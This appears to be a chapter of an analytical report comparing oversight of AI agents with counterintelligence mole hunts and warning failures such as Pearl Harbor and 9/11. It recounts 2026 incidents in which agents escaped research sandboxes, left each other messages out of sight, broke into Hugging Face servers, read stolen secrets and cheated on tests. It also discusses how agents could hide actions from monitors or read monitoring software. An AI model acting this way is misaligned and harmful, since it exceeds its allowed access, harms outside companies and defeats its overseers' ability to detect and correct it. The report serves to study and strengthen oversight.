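Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their agents' work in 2026, which is the most direct evidence that an organization can reduce the volume it has to review. Intelligence services could not have made the Japanese navy pause while they caught up. The case that most resembled overload was at Anthropic that spring, when it was producing training environments faster than it could vet them, and a person had to judge each one that the automated checks flagged. In April it froze all changes to the environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs.

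The summer pauses were mostly responses to agents that had already misbehaved. On July 20, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that the company had withdrawn a long-running model from limited internal use after the model failed in ways that existing tests had not covered. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole runs, and restored limited access. After its agents broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face that month, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on August 18.

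Anthropic paused outside security evaluations of its unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning. By August 31 the evaluations and most of the training had resumed, but the company kept some environments off until a person could review them.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company then had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents escaped by finding previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired. Training resumed on October 1 with internet access blocked.

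OpenAI itself decided to resume training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had separately found weaknesses in the company's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

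On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced another delay, which did not follow an incident. The company had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if progress on security was not good enough by January.

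So a principal can stop its agents and choose when to restart them, but it is less clear that pauses relieve overload. Apart from the April freeze, the companies used pauses mainly to repair containment and expand monitoring, not to clear a backlog of records. Each pause covered only some of the work, as OpenAI acknowledged about its summer pause, and the volume returned afterwards. OpenAI researchers' use of agents rose sharply from September to October, though some of the increase may reflect the days lost to the pause. OpenAI also expects to need more pauses, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*.

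### What slowing down costs

Companies deploy agents because they are fast and can work in large numbers, so slowing them down gives up much of the benefit. In the worked example, an organization that relied only on slowing its agents down would have to cut their work to about 2.4 percent of normal for five reviewers to check every flag. Few companies would deploy agents that did so little. OpenAI says even its more limited measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing used by the models it monitors.

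The reply is that a principal can delay just the acts that could do serious damage. In the example, 98 percent of the records involve nothing that has to wait, and the filter holds up about 210 acts a day. If agents work around the clock and reviewers work eight hours a day, about two-thirds of those acts will be flagged outside working hours and may wait until morning. That is a much smaller nuisance than stopping everything. The 2026 pauses also suggest that weak checks can lead to more lost time than strong ones, since OpenAI lost two weeks of training in the summer and another 11 days in September.

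This reply works better for approvals than for pauses that affect a whole company. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, says that pacing means taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than accepting a fixed delay. But Axios notes that nothing guarantees the companies will take enough time, partly because of market pressure.

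Anthropic shows how that pressure might work. It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, although Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to competition and to investors who want new models quickly. An ordinary company that makes an agent wait for permission to delete a database probably faces less pressure, because it loses a few hours on one task rather than falling months behind a rival.

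## The case that the closer comparison is a service's search for spies among its own staff

An intelligence service has most of a principal's powers over its own employees. It hires them, decides which files they may open, keeps records on them, and can question or reassign them. Yet one CIA employee spied for Moscow for almost nine years, and one FBI employee did so on and off for more than twenty. Some people conclude that owning the AI agents solves less than it seems to. They would take their lessons from counterintelligence, the work of finding and stopping foreign spies, and especially from the hunt for moles, the spies on a service's own staff.

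A mole is hard to find because he opens files he is allowed to open, so his spying looks much like his normal work, whereas the Japanese fleet was hard to find because it kept silent and stayed far away. An AI agent that misuses the permissions it needs for its task is hard to detect for the same reason as a mole. After two of the worst American spy cases, official reviews recorded what each service had on file and who had looked at it.

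### Aldrich Ames

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who specialized in Soviet operations, walked into the Soviet Embassy in Washington in April 1985 and asked for $50,000 in return for secrets. The FBI arrested him in February 1994. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) describes how the CIA lost almost all its Soviet sources, ten of whom the Soviets executed. Ames carried documents out of headquarters in plastic bags, knowing that guards no longer checked what employees took with them.

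The CIA had approved his meetings with Soviet officials, so they looked innocent. He was supposed to judge whether a Soviet diplomat might become a source, and he had to report each contact. By July 1985 he had stopped filing the reports. The FBI asked the CIA for them two or three times, but neither agency pursued the matter. Later, in Rome, one of his subordinates searched the office database and concluded that he was leaving out contacts with another Soviet official. She didn't tell any senior manager.

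In November 1989, a colleague reported that Ames was living beyond his means. He earned less than $70,000 a year and had just paid $540,000 in cash for a house. From then on, the government held more and more evidence against him.

| Record | What it contained | Who read it |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury reports, January 1990 | Two cash deposits and a currency exchange, about $50,000 in all | One CIA investigator, who then left on a two-month course with nobody covering for him |
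| Investigator's memo, December 1990 | The transactions, the house with no recorded mortgage, and a new Jaguar | The CIA's Office of Security, but neither of two polygraph staff who dealt with Ames recalled seeing it |
| Background report, April 1991 | Colleagues' remarks on his spending and his open safe, and one who would not be surprised if he proved to be a spy | A security officer, who saw no counterintelligence implications, and the investigator, who thought it contained nothing new |
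| FBI field office files | Numerous meetings with the Soviet diplomat in 1985 and 1986 that Ames never officially reported | FBI officials, well into 1992, after a search of headquarters files had found nothing |
| Bank records, from August 1992 | About $1 million in transfers and more than $500,000 in cash since 1985 | A joint CIA and FBI unit |

The CIA could have asked for the bank records much earlier, but officials in its Office of Security later said they hadn't known they had the legal authority to request them.

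The investigator also had reason to be cautious about signs of wealth. He had spent a year on another employee who lived far beyond his salary before learning that the money came from a spouse's inheritance. Ames told colleagues that his wife's family in Colombia was rich, and a CIA officer's brief check there in July 1991 seemed to confirm it. That report and a polygraph test that Ames passed led investigators to put the inquiry on hold in the fall.

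Meanwhile, the joint unit had listed 198 CIA employees with access to the lost operations and picked out 29, including Ames, for priority attention. If one of the 198 was the mole, the base rate was about 0.5 percent, and among the 29 it was about 3.4 percent. These rates are roughly 500 and 3,400 times the base rate of 10 in a million in the worked example. The unit still needed another year to obtain the decisive evidence, a match between the dates of Ames's deposits and his meetings with the diplomat. By October 1992, almost three years after the colleague's tip, the investigators were relatively certain that he was the mole.

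### Robert Hanssen

Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and first sold secrets to Soviet military intelligence in November 1979. He spied in three periods, from 1979 to 1981, 1985 to 1991, and 1999 to 2001, when the FBI arrested him. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003) concludes that he contributed to the execution of at least three sources, and that he escaped detection because the FBI's internal security was poor, not because he was especially clever.

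People misjudged the warnings in Ames's file, but Hanssen's file contained almost none, even though the FBI had several chances to record them. In 1990, his brother-in-law, also an FBI employee, told a supervisor about $5,000 in unexplained cash in Hanssen's dresser. The supervisor dismissed the concern, and no procedure required him to pass it on. A few years later, Hanssen broke into his colleagues' computers and then reported the break-in himself, as if he had been demonstrating a security flaw. When specialists later caught him trying to install password-breaking software, he claimed he needed it to connect a color printer. Neither computer incident was recorded in his personnel or security file.

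In 1986, the FBI set up a task force to learn how the Soviets had identified two of its most important sources, both of whom Hanssen had betrayed. The FBI's document controls were so poor that the task force could not establish who in the bureau had known about the two men. It therefore investigated nobody, and in 1987 it reported that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI.

By the late 1990s, much better evidence existed in the Automated Case Support system, the FBI's electronic case files. Hanssen repeatedly searched it for his own name, his home address and the places where he exchanged packages with the Russians, to check whether anyone was investigating him. He also ran thousands of searches for secrets that had nothing to do with his work. In the spring of 1999, he came across documents from the FBI's hunt for a mole that staff had put into the system by mistake. Hanssen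 was the mole, but the FBI suspected a CIA officer, whose name Hanssen learned within a day. In *Testimony of Kenneth H. Senser, Assistant Director, Security*, the FBI's security chief stressed that Hanssen had no need to hack the system, because his ordinary permissions let him browse it freely.

The Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs' *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002) concluded that an auditing program "would surely have flagged" Hanssen's searches about himself. The Inspector General found that the case system had an audit function, as Justice Department regulations required, but that the FBI rarely used it. The FBI reviewed an employee's audit trail only after an allegation of wrongdoing, so it would not read Hanssen's until it already suspected him, even though the trail was probably the best reason to do so.

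Claims about what somebody would surely have noticed deserve some doubt because they were made after the arrest. An auditor in 1999 could not have known which addresses Hanssen used for his exchanges, but would have known his name and where he lived. A simple program could have compared every search with the details of the person making it, though it would have been less useful if many innocent employees looked themselves up out of curiosity. The Inspector General thought Hanssen would have struggled to invent an innocent explanation for searching so often.

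The FBI was slow to fix the problem. In 2003, its audits still depended on the staff in charge of each case. It had no outside auditor and got no immediate warning when someone attempted unauthorized access. GCN (2007) reports that a follow-up review four years later found that system security was better, but some improvements were still incomplete or lacking.

### Checks that do not wait for a suspicion

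The Inspector General wanted the FBI to replace a security program based on trust with one based on deterrence and detection, including a permanent unit that would ask every day whether a spy had got in. The equivalent for agents is a check that runs on every record, whether or not anyone suspects the agent. Anthropic's monitors already do this, so the company avoids the FBI's mistake of relying on trust. Many smaller organizations probably don't check every record, especially those whose logs don't distinguish an agent's actions from those of the employee whose account it uses.

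Both moles also got close to the people looking for them. Hanssen could read about the mole hunt from his desk. Ames offered to set up a group to review all the CIA's Soviet cases for signs of trouble, and he later spent almost a year in the Counterintelligence Center, where some managers already knew of the doubts about him. An AI agent would be in a similar position if it could read the monitoring software, the reports on past incidents or the list of seeded tests. This could easily happen in a company whose agents write most of its code, because someone may assign an agent to work on the monitors.

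A further lesson is to collect records of small violations in one place. The commission found that the FBI could not identify employees who repeatedly broke security rules, because several offices handled violations and none tracked them all. A principal could make the same mistake by treating each transcript as a separate case. One run may last only a few hours and contain a single minor breach, while the same model commits that breach in hundreds of other runs. The closest equivalent to a personnel file for an agent is therefore a file on the model that covers every run in which the organization has used it.

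Deterrence transfers less well to AI agents. Hanssen said he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very great. A service can be satisfied with employees who behave because they expect to be caught, but this is not enough for an organization overseeing AI agents, because an agent that behaves only when it expects a check will pass the tests it recognizes and may misbehave elsewhere.

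### Where agents are easier to investigate

The evidence that exposed Ames came from his private life. He met Soviet officers in Vienna, Bogotá and Caracas, and kept money in Switzerland. An AI agent has no such private life, because everything it does goes through computers. If the principal owns those computers, it can in theory log all of this activity. There can still be gaps, such as the flaw at OpenAI that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring.

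An agent's lack of a private life can also make its transcript harder to check. Ames could leave meetings out of his reports, but he could not change his bank's records. If an agent's transcript is incomplete or someone has altered it, the principal needs another record that the agent did not write, and there may not be one.

A principal can also act on a suspicion about an AI agent without alerting it. According to the December 1990 memo on Ames, quick action was needed because his managers could not keep restricting his access without making him suspicious. In fact, they hardly restricted it, and after the colleague's tip he worked in posts that gave him data on almost every American double-agent operation. A principal can stop an AI agent and start a fresh copy with fewer permissions, and the copy will have no record of the earlier permissions unless a stored note or shared document mentions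 them.

Re-running an agent has no real equivalent in the search for moles. The CIA could not return Ames to April 1985 and see what he would do. Its nearest equivalent was a test in late 1985 to see whether the Soviets were intercepting its communications, which produced no discernible reaction. The test could cast doubt on interception as the explanation, but it could not identify Ames, who was carrying papers out of the building.

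The KGB, the Soviet security service, also worked to protect Ames. It spread word among its own staff that a former CIA employee, Edward Lee Howard, was mainly to blame for the losses. In 1988, it had one of its officers suggest that five of the lost operations had failed through careless work by the CIA or its sources, and American analysts spent much of the next two years on the claim. An AI agent acting on its own has no outside helper to plant false leads, which makes the investigator's job considerably easier. That advantage disappears if an outsider is directing the agent or other agents cover for it.

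Howard really was a spy, which made him a convincing explanation for the CIA's losses. But he could plausibly account for fewer than half of the more than 20 operations that the agency lost in that period. A principal that traces an incident to one faulty model can make a similar error if it stops investigating before checking whether that model accounts for the whole incident.

### One disposition in many copies

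The comparison is weakest on how many might misbehave. A service employs thousands of people with different characters, and very few of them become spies, but an organization may run thousands of copies of one model, all with the same trained dispositions. If the model tends to misbehave in a certain situation, any copy in that situation may do so.

When Anthropic re-ran one of Claude Mythos 5's July incidents in simulation, the model acted outside the test environment in about 45 percent of runs. If a thousand copies had met the same situation and behaved as they did in the simulation, about 450 would have done so. By contrast, a mole hunter who learns that one employee is a spy has no reason to think that nearly half of the others are too.

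This complicates the base-rate argument, which treats serious problems as reliably rare. An average of ten serious problems a day could mean ten every day, or almost none for months and then hundreds at once when a new task triggers a shared tendency. The burst would do more damage in a day, but it would also be easier to notice.

In the worked example, five reviewers check 240 of about 10,000 flags a day, chosen at random, so any one serious problem has about a 2 percent chance of reaching a person that day. But if 100 copies do the same forbidden thing on the same day, the chance that a reviewer sees at least one of them is about 90 percent. The principal can then search for the rest and withdraw the model, which stops every copy. By contrast, catching Ames did not stop Hanssen, who resumed spying five years later.

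The 90 percent figure assumes that the filter has an independent 98 percent chance of flagging each problem. But copies that misbehave in the same way leave similar transcripts, so a filter that misses one may miss all 100, and its average detection rate wouldn't reveal this weakness. A shared disposition is easier to deal with than a mole if the filter can recognize the behavior, but much harder if it can't.

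### How often agents conceal what they do

Agents resemble moles more closely if they hide their misconduct. The evaluator METR collected cases for its *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026), and its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR scores each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and deception (the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal its actions).

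Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent in the 44 incidents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its transcript or other logs. METR therefore judges that routine monitoring could catch all 44 if somebody applied it.

These numbers describe only the incidents METR collected. They don't show that agents conceal what they do in 57 percent of all misconduct cases, and they don't measure how often misconduct occurs. METR found more than 100 solutions in its own capability tests that it judged to be cheating, and it chose 18 incidents from those tests because they seemed the most interesting. Another 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes on its models, three came from an OpenAI blog post, and companies shared the other two anonymously.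 Anthropic's large share may only reflect how much it discloses. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehavior, which makes the collection a somewhat better guide to ordinary work.

The severity scores are also less certain than the counts. METR sorted the incidents into four tiers by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent, and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank them within each tier. Seven of the incidents came from that model's own system card.

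It also matters whether the agent misled a person or only a piece of software. A coding agent that writes a program to produce the expected answers without solving the problem may fool automated grading software, but a programmer who read the code would see the trick at once. An agent that tells its user it ran a safety check when it did not is misleading a person. METR's overall counts do not separate the two. The 18 incidents from METR's own tests were attempts to cheat, and an agent can sometimes cheat on a test by fooling only the software that scores it. The clearest evidence of a danger to human judgment is the five incidents, about 11 percent of the whole collection, that could have withstood closer review.

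A principal needs different defenses against each kind of deception. If an agent fools a grader, a person who reads the transcript may still discover what happened, so spot checks help. If the agent's account could fool that person too, more reading may not be enough, and the reviewer needs evidence from outside that account, such as the computer's log of which commands ran.

On this evidence, AI agents have not hidden what they did much better than the two moles did. Ames left his office in Rome with shopping bags full of classified papers, and Hanssen deposited the KGB's cash under his own name at a bank a block from FBI headquarters. The moles went undetected as long as they did partly because nobody applied routine checks. METR's reassuring conclusion about AI agents depends on such checks being applied.

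METR's finding that no agent erased its traces is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the collection can include only incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed. An agent that had removed the evidence would be the least likely to appear in it. Similarly, a 1999 list of known spies in the FBI would have left out Hanssen, who had not yet been caught. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe cases.

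## Whether failures come from too much material or from warnings nobody acts on

A check helps only if somebody acts on the results. The CIA had a colleague's tip about Aldrich Ames for almost three years before investigators obtained his bank records, and several officials read evidence against him in that time. If most intelligence failures are like this one, better filters are the wrong remedy, because people may still not act on a correct warning.

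The two explanations can be roughly told apart. If the failure came from too much material, nobody read the warning, or somebody read it too late or too hastily, and a lighter workload would have changed the outcome. If it came from judgment, somebody read the warning in time and decided not to act, so more readers would have made little difference.

### Betts and Schelling

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that the major intelligence failures came mainly from the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, rather than from analysts overlooking relevant data.

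Sensible people have a reason to dismiss warnings. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office official who served from 1903 to 1950. Every year, worried colleagues predicted war and he denied it. He said he was wrong only twice, which made him right about 96 percent of the time, but he had failed to predict either war.

A false warning also damages the credibility of the person who gave it. Israel's military command thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than in October, when Egypt and Syria attacked. David Elazar, the chief of staff, lost credibility when no attack came in May. He complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers, and in October he was right but could not persuade his colleagues.

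Betts did not think reorganization would fix these problems. The Israelis went wrong in 1973 largely because they trusted finished assessments over fresh warning signs. A year later, in the Cyprus crisis, American officials went wrong partly because they trusted the latest raw reports over finished assessments. A rule against one mistake encourages the other. He had similar doubts about worst-case analysis and appointing a devil's advocate. In his view, the usual proposals either take more time than leaders have or create new problems while solving old ones.

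The remark about leaders' time weakens the contrast between ignored warnings and overload. When Betts worked briefly as a junior member of the National Security Council staff, he never had time to read all the analyses relevant to his job. A leader who dismisses a correct estimate may have spent only two minutes on it. So part of what Betts attributes to leaders' judgment is the shortage of attention that Simon described, affecting leaders instead of analysts.

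The economist Thomas Schelling offered another explanation in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor (much of it reprinted on the blog SKMurphy, 2018). Schelling thought that few governments had ever been more expectant than the American government in 1941, but that it expected the wrong thing. He blamed "a poverty of expectations", a habit of worrying about a few dangers because they are familiar rather than because they are likely. Planners find a danger strange because they have never considered it seriously, assume it is improbable because it is strange, and so never consider it.

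Extra readers would not help with this, because they would all look for the same few dangers. But Schelling's list of what goes wrong in a government does include a problem of volume, the alarm that sounds so often that somebody disconnects it. It also includes the guard who is afraid to wake a superior, the danger that everyone assumes somebody else is handling, and people who cannot act until they are sure, which is usually too late.

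### The warnings before September 11, 2001

Al Qaeda's attacks of September 11, 2001, are a good test because investigators later established who had seen each warning. *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, covers the months before the attacks.

Counterterrorism officials had a great deal of material. On May 24 alone, they dealt with alleged plots in Yemen and Italy and a possible cell in Canada. Between January 20 and September 10, the president's daily intelligence brief carried more than 40 articles related to Osama bin Laden. The August 6 article was the 36th, and the first devoted to a possible attack inside the United States. The FBI's head of counterterrorism told the commission he wished he had had 500 analysts examining the bin Laden threat instead of two.

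Leaders did act on these reports abroad. They closed the embassy in Yemen, moved warships out of port in Bahrain and worked with some 20 countries to disrupt suspected cells. They did far less at home, partly because officials presumed that an attack with no stated location would again be overseas. The agencies responsible for foreign intelligence watched for threats abroad, while domestic agencies waited for evidence of cells already in the country. Nobody was looking for foreigners who would enter the United States to attack it. The government was alert but had narrow expectations, which is close to what Schelling described.

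Three specific leads could have widened them.

In July 2001, an FBI agent in Phoenix sent a memo to headquarters and to two agents in New York, warning that bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. He recommended that the FBI list the schools, contact them, discuss his theory with other agencies and seek visa information on applicants. Nobody acted on these recommendations, and the headquarters managers he addressed the memo to did not see it until after the September 11 attacks.

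Of the three leads, the Phoenix memo looks most like a case of overload. In *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information*, the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General urged the FBI to give its analysts a reasonable workload. It reported that an assistant in an administrative unit assigned leads from the counterterrorism section's general queue on top of other duties. But it also found that analysts could close a lead by reassigning it, as happened with the memo, and could make important decisions without consulting a supervisor. A less busy analyst could have closed the memo in the same way.

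The memo would not have exposed the plot. Its author was thinking of a bomb on board an aircraft, not of suicide pilots. But the commission thought it might have made headquarters take the next lead more seriously.

On August 15, the FBI's Minneapolis office opened an investigation of Zacarias Moussaoui, a French national who knew little about flying but wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. The case agent concluded that he was an extremist preparing for some future attack, and immigration officers arrested him for overstaying his visa. To search his laptop, the office sought a special intelligence warrant, which required evidence that he was working for a foreign power. French officials linked him to a rebel leader in Chechnya, but FBI headquarters did not think that was enough evidence for the warrant.

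The dispute was partly legal, and headquarters may have applied the standard as it understood it. But the two offices also disagreed about the danger. A headquarters agent complained that Minneapolis had worded its request to get people "spun up". The Minneapolis supervisor replied that he was trying to keep someone from crashing a plane into the World Trade Center, and the agent told him that was not going to happen. The agent heard the warning in time and rejected it, as Betts would predict.

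Volume mattered more in London, where officials had many other terrorism inquiries and did not treat the FBI's August request about Moussaoui as a priority. After the attacks, they immediately asked their intelligence collectors about him and learned two days later that he had attended an al Qaeda training camp. The commission concluded that this information would have broken the deadlock over the warrant.

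In January 2000, the CIA followed Khalid al Mihdhar, a future September 11 hijacker, to a meeting of suspected terrorists in Malaysia and learned that he had an American visa. In March, a cable reported that Nawaf al Hazmi, another future hijacker, had flown to Los Angeles. Several people in the CIA's bin Laden unit opened the cable, but none acted on it.

On June 11, 2001, a CIA analyst attended a meeting in New York where an FBI colleague showed agents surveillance photographs from Malaysia. The analyst knew about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight. Nobody asked him what he knew, and he did not volunteer it. He later said he was not authorized to answer FBI questions about CIA information. Mihdhar received a new visa two days after the meeting and flew to New York on July 4.

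The later search of the files is the best evidence against the volume explanation. That summer, a CIA officer asked an FBI analyst to go through the Malaysia material again in her free time. She found the cable about Mihdhar's visa on July 24, the day she started. On August 21 she found the cable about Hazmi's flight and immediately understood its importance. One part-time reader found the crucial documents in four weeks, once somebody had asked her to look.

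The search that followed was slow for other reasons. Her FBI colleague sent a request to the New York office on August 28 and marked it "routine", which gave the office 30 days to respond. A single agent took it on as his first counterterrorism lead. More experienced investigators stayed out of the search because officials misunderstood the rules on sharing intelligence with criminal investigators. The commission wrote that finding the two men before September 11 would have taken luck as well as skill.

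Betts's argument fits these cases if it covers everyone who received a warning, not only leaders. Senior officials heard the general warnings and took them seriously, but the specific ones mostly got no further than analysts, supervisors and lawyers below them. The commission found no evidence that anyone had briefed the FBI's acting director on Moussaoui. The CIA's director did receive a briefing, titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but saw no connection to al Qaeda and considered it the FBI's case.

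Schelling's argument suggests a more practical remedy, which is to list in advance the signs to watch for. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight — and Hindsight*, another chapter of the same report, the CIA's Counterterrorist Center never drew up a list of telltale indicators for an attack using aircraft, such as, perhaps, a suspected terrorist training to fly large jets. Nobody had told the agencies to watch for this, so neither the Phoenix memo nor Moussaoui's arrest matched anything they were looking for.

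### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and OpenAI had switched off some of the agents' safeguards to measure what they could do. They looked for the answers instead of solving the tasks. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one server process to having administrative access across several groups of servers.

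OpenAI published a technical report on August 26 with a detailed chronology, including several occasions when its staff noticed something wrong.

| Date | What came to light | Who knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Agents were leaving one another messages on an internal service, and some had reached the internet without permission | An internal team | OpenAI reports no response |
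| June 27 | A security tool detected suspicious scanning inside the research network | On-call responders, who traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the messages | Advised that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | Agents had taken administrator-level control of the internal service | Incident responders | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
| July 7 | Nothing new | Leaders in charge of incident response, who knew of the compromise but did not grasp the role of the messages | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
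| July 11 to 13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI | Nothing |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in | The public, and OpenAI by July 17 | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual activity on the internal service | OpenAI's responders | Began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours later |
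| July 20 | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Both companies | Compared evidence, linked the two cases and began containment |

A list like this leaves out the noise around the warnings, as many accounts of Pearl Harbor do. OpenAI does not report how many other alerts its responders handled in those weeks, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the important ones stood out. The record of what staff did with each warning is more informative.

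Volume could help explain why the first warning did not come sooner. The first message dates from May 12, about two weeks before a team noticed anything. OpenAI later reviewed the reasoning from millions of past runs and found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks during one of the main model's training runs. People could not have read all those records as they came in, and no filter flagged this pattern.

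The amount of material is a much weaker excuse after May 26, because a team had already found the signal. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not realize that the message board existed or why it mattered. The team's observation apparently either did not reach the people who could act on it or did not convince them. Either way, the failure resembles the handling of the Phoenix memo more than the loss of one report among thousands.

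The June 27 decision is the clearest case in which the problem was judgment rather than too much material. The responders investigated the alert, identified the run that had caused it, and found that agents were using the service both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. They still advised against stopping the run. In their defense, OpenAI had set these agents a hacking test, so an agent scanning a network could look as if it was doing its job. Security analysts routinely see alerts with harmless causes like this, which may have made the responders less suspicious, but they had read this alert and understood much of it.

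The problem was hard to miss on July 5, because the agents' heavy use of the internal service had made it stop working the night before. The responders moved quickly to close the security holes they had found. OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7 because staff had judged that repairing the service was enough, not because a warning had gone unread. Within about a day, agents had reached the internet again by another route.

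Schelling's argument helps explain why. The responders fixed the part of the problem they recognized. Security staff know what to do about a vulnerable server, but a group of agents sharing discoveries and looking for another way out was unfamiliar. OpenAI now says such behavior does not always fit its traditional categories of safety and security incidents.

Narrow expectations also explain the silence from July 11 to 13 better than the volume of material or a bad decision by the staff on duty. OpenAI already had software that monitored chains of thought, but it had chosen to use it mainly on the coding agents its employees worked with, not on research runs, where the breach happened.

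The same goes for OpenAI's first response to Hugging Face's announcement. Less than two weeks after finding its own agents in control of an internal server, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a possible victim. It does not mention anyone suspecting its agents. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's own alert led responders to investigate. They connected the agents to the intrusion the next day, because the agents' files contained credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. The responders did act on a warning, but six days after the intrusion had ended.

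OpenAI could have had a telltale indicator too. ExploitGym's creators had suggested that some of its tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898. These were 22 percent of the tasks but 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked. Reviewers who looked first at long runs on unsolved tasks would have had far less to read and a much better chance of finding the trouble. OpenAI found this pattern only afterwards, but it could have acted on the creators' suggestion earlier.

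Outside critics have not always separated the two explanations. Sabin (2026) writes in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, alleges that the company "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. On OpenAI's own chronology, "ignored" fits June 27 better, and "missed" fits the intrusion itself. About two weeks passed between the first message and the team's observation, and another 46 days passed between that observation and the breach, so most of the lost time came after someone had noticed.

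The state also attributes the breach to a culture that put growth ahead of safety. If so, the staff's decisions resulted from pressure from above. No court has tested that claim. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes a company spokesperson who says the lawsuit singles out OpenAI for a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

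### What OpenAI changed

Most of OpenAI's new rules deal with what staff do after an alert. The company has connected its chain-of-thought monitors to a system meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment. OpenAI's rule for these alerts is to pause unless staff conclusively identify a false positive within 30 minutes. When OpenAI published the report, it was also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the page.

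These rules address two of the failures on Schelling's list. A guard who has standing permission to wake people doesn't have to fear a superior's anger, and staff no longer have to be certain of the danger before they act. OpenAI is also writing down which behaviors require escalation, including unauthorized coordination between agents, and who may pause work or approve restarting it. If those rules had existed in May, the team that saw the messages would have known it had to report them.

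The case for pausing first can be put as a simple inequality. Let p be the probability that an alert is real, L the loss that a pause would prevent, and C the cost of the pause. Pausing is worthwhile when:

**p × L > C, or p > C / L**

Volume still matters because it affects p, which for a typical alert is the filter's precision. In the worked example, one filter had a precision of about 0.1 percent, so pausing at every flag would be worthwhile only if the loss from a real incident were at least 1,000 times the loss from a pause. Adding a second filter with independent errors raised precision to 8.8 percent, which lowered the required ratio to about 11. A break-in at another company probably does far more than 11 times the harm of losing a few hours of computing. Most ordinary mistakes by agents would not, which is a good reason to limit the rule to the most severe alerts.

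The rule will last only if those alerts are rare. If staff had to pause important research several times a day for false alarms, they would soon press for a higher threshold or stop taking the alerts seriously.

The rule's wording also leaves unclear whether "false positive" covers real events that staff consider harmless. On June 27, the security tool correctly detected scanning, but the responders thought the activity did not warrant stopping the run. The new rule would have required a pause if only incorrect detections count as false positives, but under the broader meaning, the same people could have reached the same decision. OpenAI's list of behaviors that require escalation should help, provided that staff cannot excuse a listed behavior because the agent was taking a hacking test.

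The rule would probably have made a difference on July 19. The security tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and responders didn't begin stopping the runs until 17:37. Even if notifying staff had taken the full 30 minutes and investigating had taken another 30, they would have paused the runs at about 13:03, before the agents read the secrets. This assumes that the company would have classed the alert as one of the most severe, and that the rule for pages from a chain-of-thought monitor would also have applied to pages from a security tool.

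IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes the state's account of a later incident on September 20, when an agent escaped its test environment during training and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. If that is accurate, the monitor worked, but the response took about four times the 30-minute limit. OpenAI's newer 35-second stop would shorten such a delay only if a monitor triggered it.

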